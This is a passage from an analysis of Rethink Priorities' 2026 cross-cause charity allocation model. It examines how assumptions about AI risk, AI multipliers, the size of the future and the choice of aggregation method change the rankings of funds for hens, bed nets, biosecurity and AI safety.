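Separate multipliers make sense because AI may affect the causes in opposite ways. Davis suggested that AI could make it vastly cheaper to monitor animals' welfare, which would justify a multiplier above 1. Leong thought that people who work on biosecurity could switch to new tasks more easily than animal advocates. Davis agreed this was possible and could imagine giving biosecurity and nuclear work their own discounts in future versions.

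The multipliers also address Leong's original doubt. At Rethink Priorities' animal weights, Duffy's hen campaigns are 59 times as cost-effective as bed nets. AI progress would reverse that ranking only if it removed more than 98% of the hen campaigns' value and left the nets' value unchanged. With the low animal weights, the hen campaigns lead by a factor of less than four, so a multiplier of about 0.26 on their value is enough to reverse the ranking. Someone who expects hen campaigns to be obsolete soon therefore has reason to change the ranking only if they also doubt the hens' moral weight.

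In other respects the new input is less flexible than the old one. The discount was set for each worldview, so it could vary with views about AI. Rethink Priorities now lists the effect of transformative AI among the estimates that are the same for every worldview, alongside each fund's cost-effectiveness and diminishing returns. The Cross-Cause Fund's own allocation therefore reflects disagreement about hens and risk, but not about how much AI will change charities' work. A single multiplier also covers all periods, though Davis had wanted to allow for effects that arrive at different times in different causes.

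A positive multiplier can't change a fund's score from negative to positive. Suppose a donor thinks better AI tools will double what safety researchers achieve and enters 2 for the AI fund. Under an upside-sceptical worldview, the fund's score is negative, so doubling it makes the fund look twice as harmful. The donor probably meant that successes would become more likely or backfires rarer, which a multiplier can't represent.

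### The sensitivity analysis

When a reader asked in May 2026 how much the results depend on the weight given to the far future, Duffy said that the team was preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis and would release it soon. As of 18 November 2026, Rethink Priorities was still asking readers to "check back soon" and appeared not to have published one. It also says that it uses sensitivity analyses to see which assumptions affect the allocation most, so the team presumably has some results. Davis's remark about the 90% discount is the most specific result about AI that it has made public.

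The four comparisons above change one input at a time. Analysts also vary all the inputs together, drawing each from a range and rerunning the model many times to see which input best predicts the result. Rethink Priorities says it is working on an analysis of how changes in its input distributions affect the recommendations. The fund estimates come from simulations, but most of the model's inputs are still single figures, which would first have to be replaced with distributions. Rethink Priorities planned to do this later in 2026.

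For a donor who looks only a few generations ahead, we can roughly estimate how much each input matters. Suppose the probability of AI extinction could be anywhere from 0.38% to 10%. Guesses at the fraction of the assumed risk that $1 billion would remove run from about 0.001% in Jones's baseline to about 0.7% in the best of Duffy's scenarios 1 to 9, if the risk there is 10%. If every order of magnitude within each range is equally likely and the two inputs are independent, the probability accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the result (measured on a logarithmic scale) and the fraction removed accounts for the rest. Better evidence about what AI grants achieve would therefore help this donor about four times as much as better forecasts of the risk.

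The most useful thing to publish about the AI fund in the 2026 model would be its allocation at several probabilities of AI catastrophe under each of the six aggregation methods. The average across methods could barely change even if the allocation under individual methods went from nothing to a large share, and donors who trust one of those methods would want to know that.

### Why the probability moved

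Whatever changes a donor's mind about the probability of catastrophe usually changes the donor's other estimates too, so a test that varies only that probability misses those effects.

Suppose a donor raises their probability of AI catastrophe from 5% to 20% because they now think aligning AI is much harder than they had thought. If that also means a grant removes only a quarter as large a share of the risk, the grant's value hasn't changed. Another donor makes the same revision because they think companies will cut corners on known safety methods. That donor may believe that money spent on regulation now removes a larger share of the risk than before, so its value rises more than fourfold. A third donor moves from 5% to 7% because powerful systems look nearer, which raises the risk but leaves less time for research to pay off. Carlsmith's separate steps help donors identify which part of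 the argument changed.

The size of the future may be correlated with the risk, which has the opposite effect. An AI capable of killing everybody could probably also help people settle other stars if it were safe. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to stall or to continue. If it stalls, the extinction risk is 1% and the future is worth 1 unit. If it continues, the risk is 19% and the future is worth 1,000 units. Multiplying the average risk by the average value gives an expected loss of about 50 units, but the correct figure, the average of the two products, is about 95. Treating risk and value as independent therefore nearly halves the estimated value of preventing an AI catastrophe.

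Sentinel Bio's score also depends on AI risk if AI systems might help create the pathogens that biosecurity work defends against. Suppose a fifth of AI extinction risk runs through engineered pathogens, and that Sentinel Bio's published score already includes this. With the tournament experts' 3% for AI and 1% for pandemics, the fund addresses a total risk of 1.6%. Multiplying AI risk by ten raises that to 7%, so Sentinel Bio's score rises more than fourfold while the AI fund's rises tenfold. The AI fund still reaches only 22% of Sentinel Bio's score. By simple proportion it could never pass 26%, however high the AI risk, so the ranking that looked most sensitive to the AI input would barely depend on it.

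### Effects that the models leave out

Other donors read the same forecasts, so their giving may change too. If everyone's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe doubles and other donors double their giving to AI safety in response, the next dollar does as much good as before, assuming its value halves each time funding doubles. A donor who is more worried about AI than others therefore has a much stronger reason to move money than one whose worry has only risen along with everyone else's. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it does not model how one funder's grants attract or displace another's, and thinks displacement is a bigger problem in fields with more money. It tries to limit the problem by choosing funds that are in touch with other funders in their field.

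Beliefs about AI also affect when to give. Rethink Priorities considers it plausible that transformative AI will arrive within a decade, which it says could bring large investment returns and new things to fund. It therefore suggests that risk-neutral donors consider saving a decent proportion of their money, though investments could also lose their value or governments could seize the gains. It recommends that donors give more now if they are worried about AI safety or doubt that transformative AI will come within a decade. A donor whose estimate of AI risk rises may have more reason to change when they give than which fund they give to. The allocation model cannot show this, because it produces a percentage split and has no option to wait.

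### The choice of model

All the comparisons so far change the model's numbers but keep its structure. Davis warns in *We Should be Uncertain about Cause Prioritization in Philanthropy* that results can be fragile to changes in assumptions or approach, even within one broad theory.

Under the time of perils, which the 2026 model largely assumes, raising the AI risk input can increase the AI fund's score tenfold. If extinction risk instead stays constant in every century, a rise in AI risk still improves the AI fund's score relative to Sentinel Bio's, but largely by lowering Sentinel Bio's. With AI at 66% of the total risk, even an unlimited rise could increase the AI fund's own score by no more than half.

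A donor who is unsure which of two such models to trust can average their scores within a single worldview or treat them as separate worldviews, each with its own share of the budget. This choice can matter more than the uncertainty itself. Suppose the donor gives 70% credence to a model in which the AI fund scores 10³⁰ and 30% to one that ignores everything after a century and scores the fund below bed nets. If the donor averages the scores, the AI fund gets 7 × 10²⁹, and bed nets get no money at any plausible probability of AI catastrophe. If the donor treats the models as separate worldviews, bed nets get 30% of the money, though a higher AI forecast might move some of it to the AI fund. Rethink Priorities used separate worldviews when it included ones that ignore everything after a century. It averaged within a worldview over wide ranges for the size of the future, which is why the largest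 futures determined the scores of all three catastrophic-risk funds.
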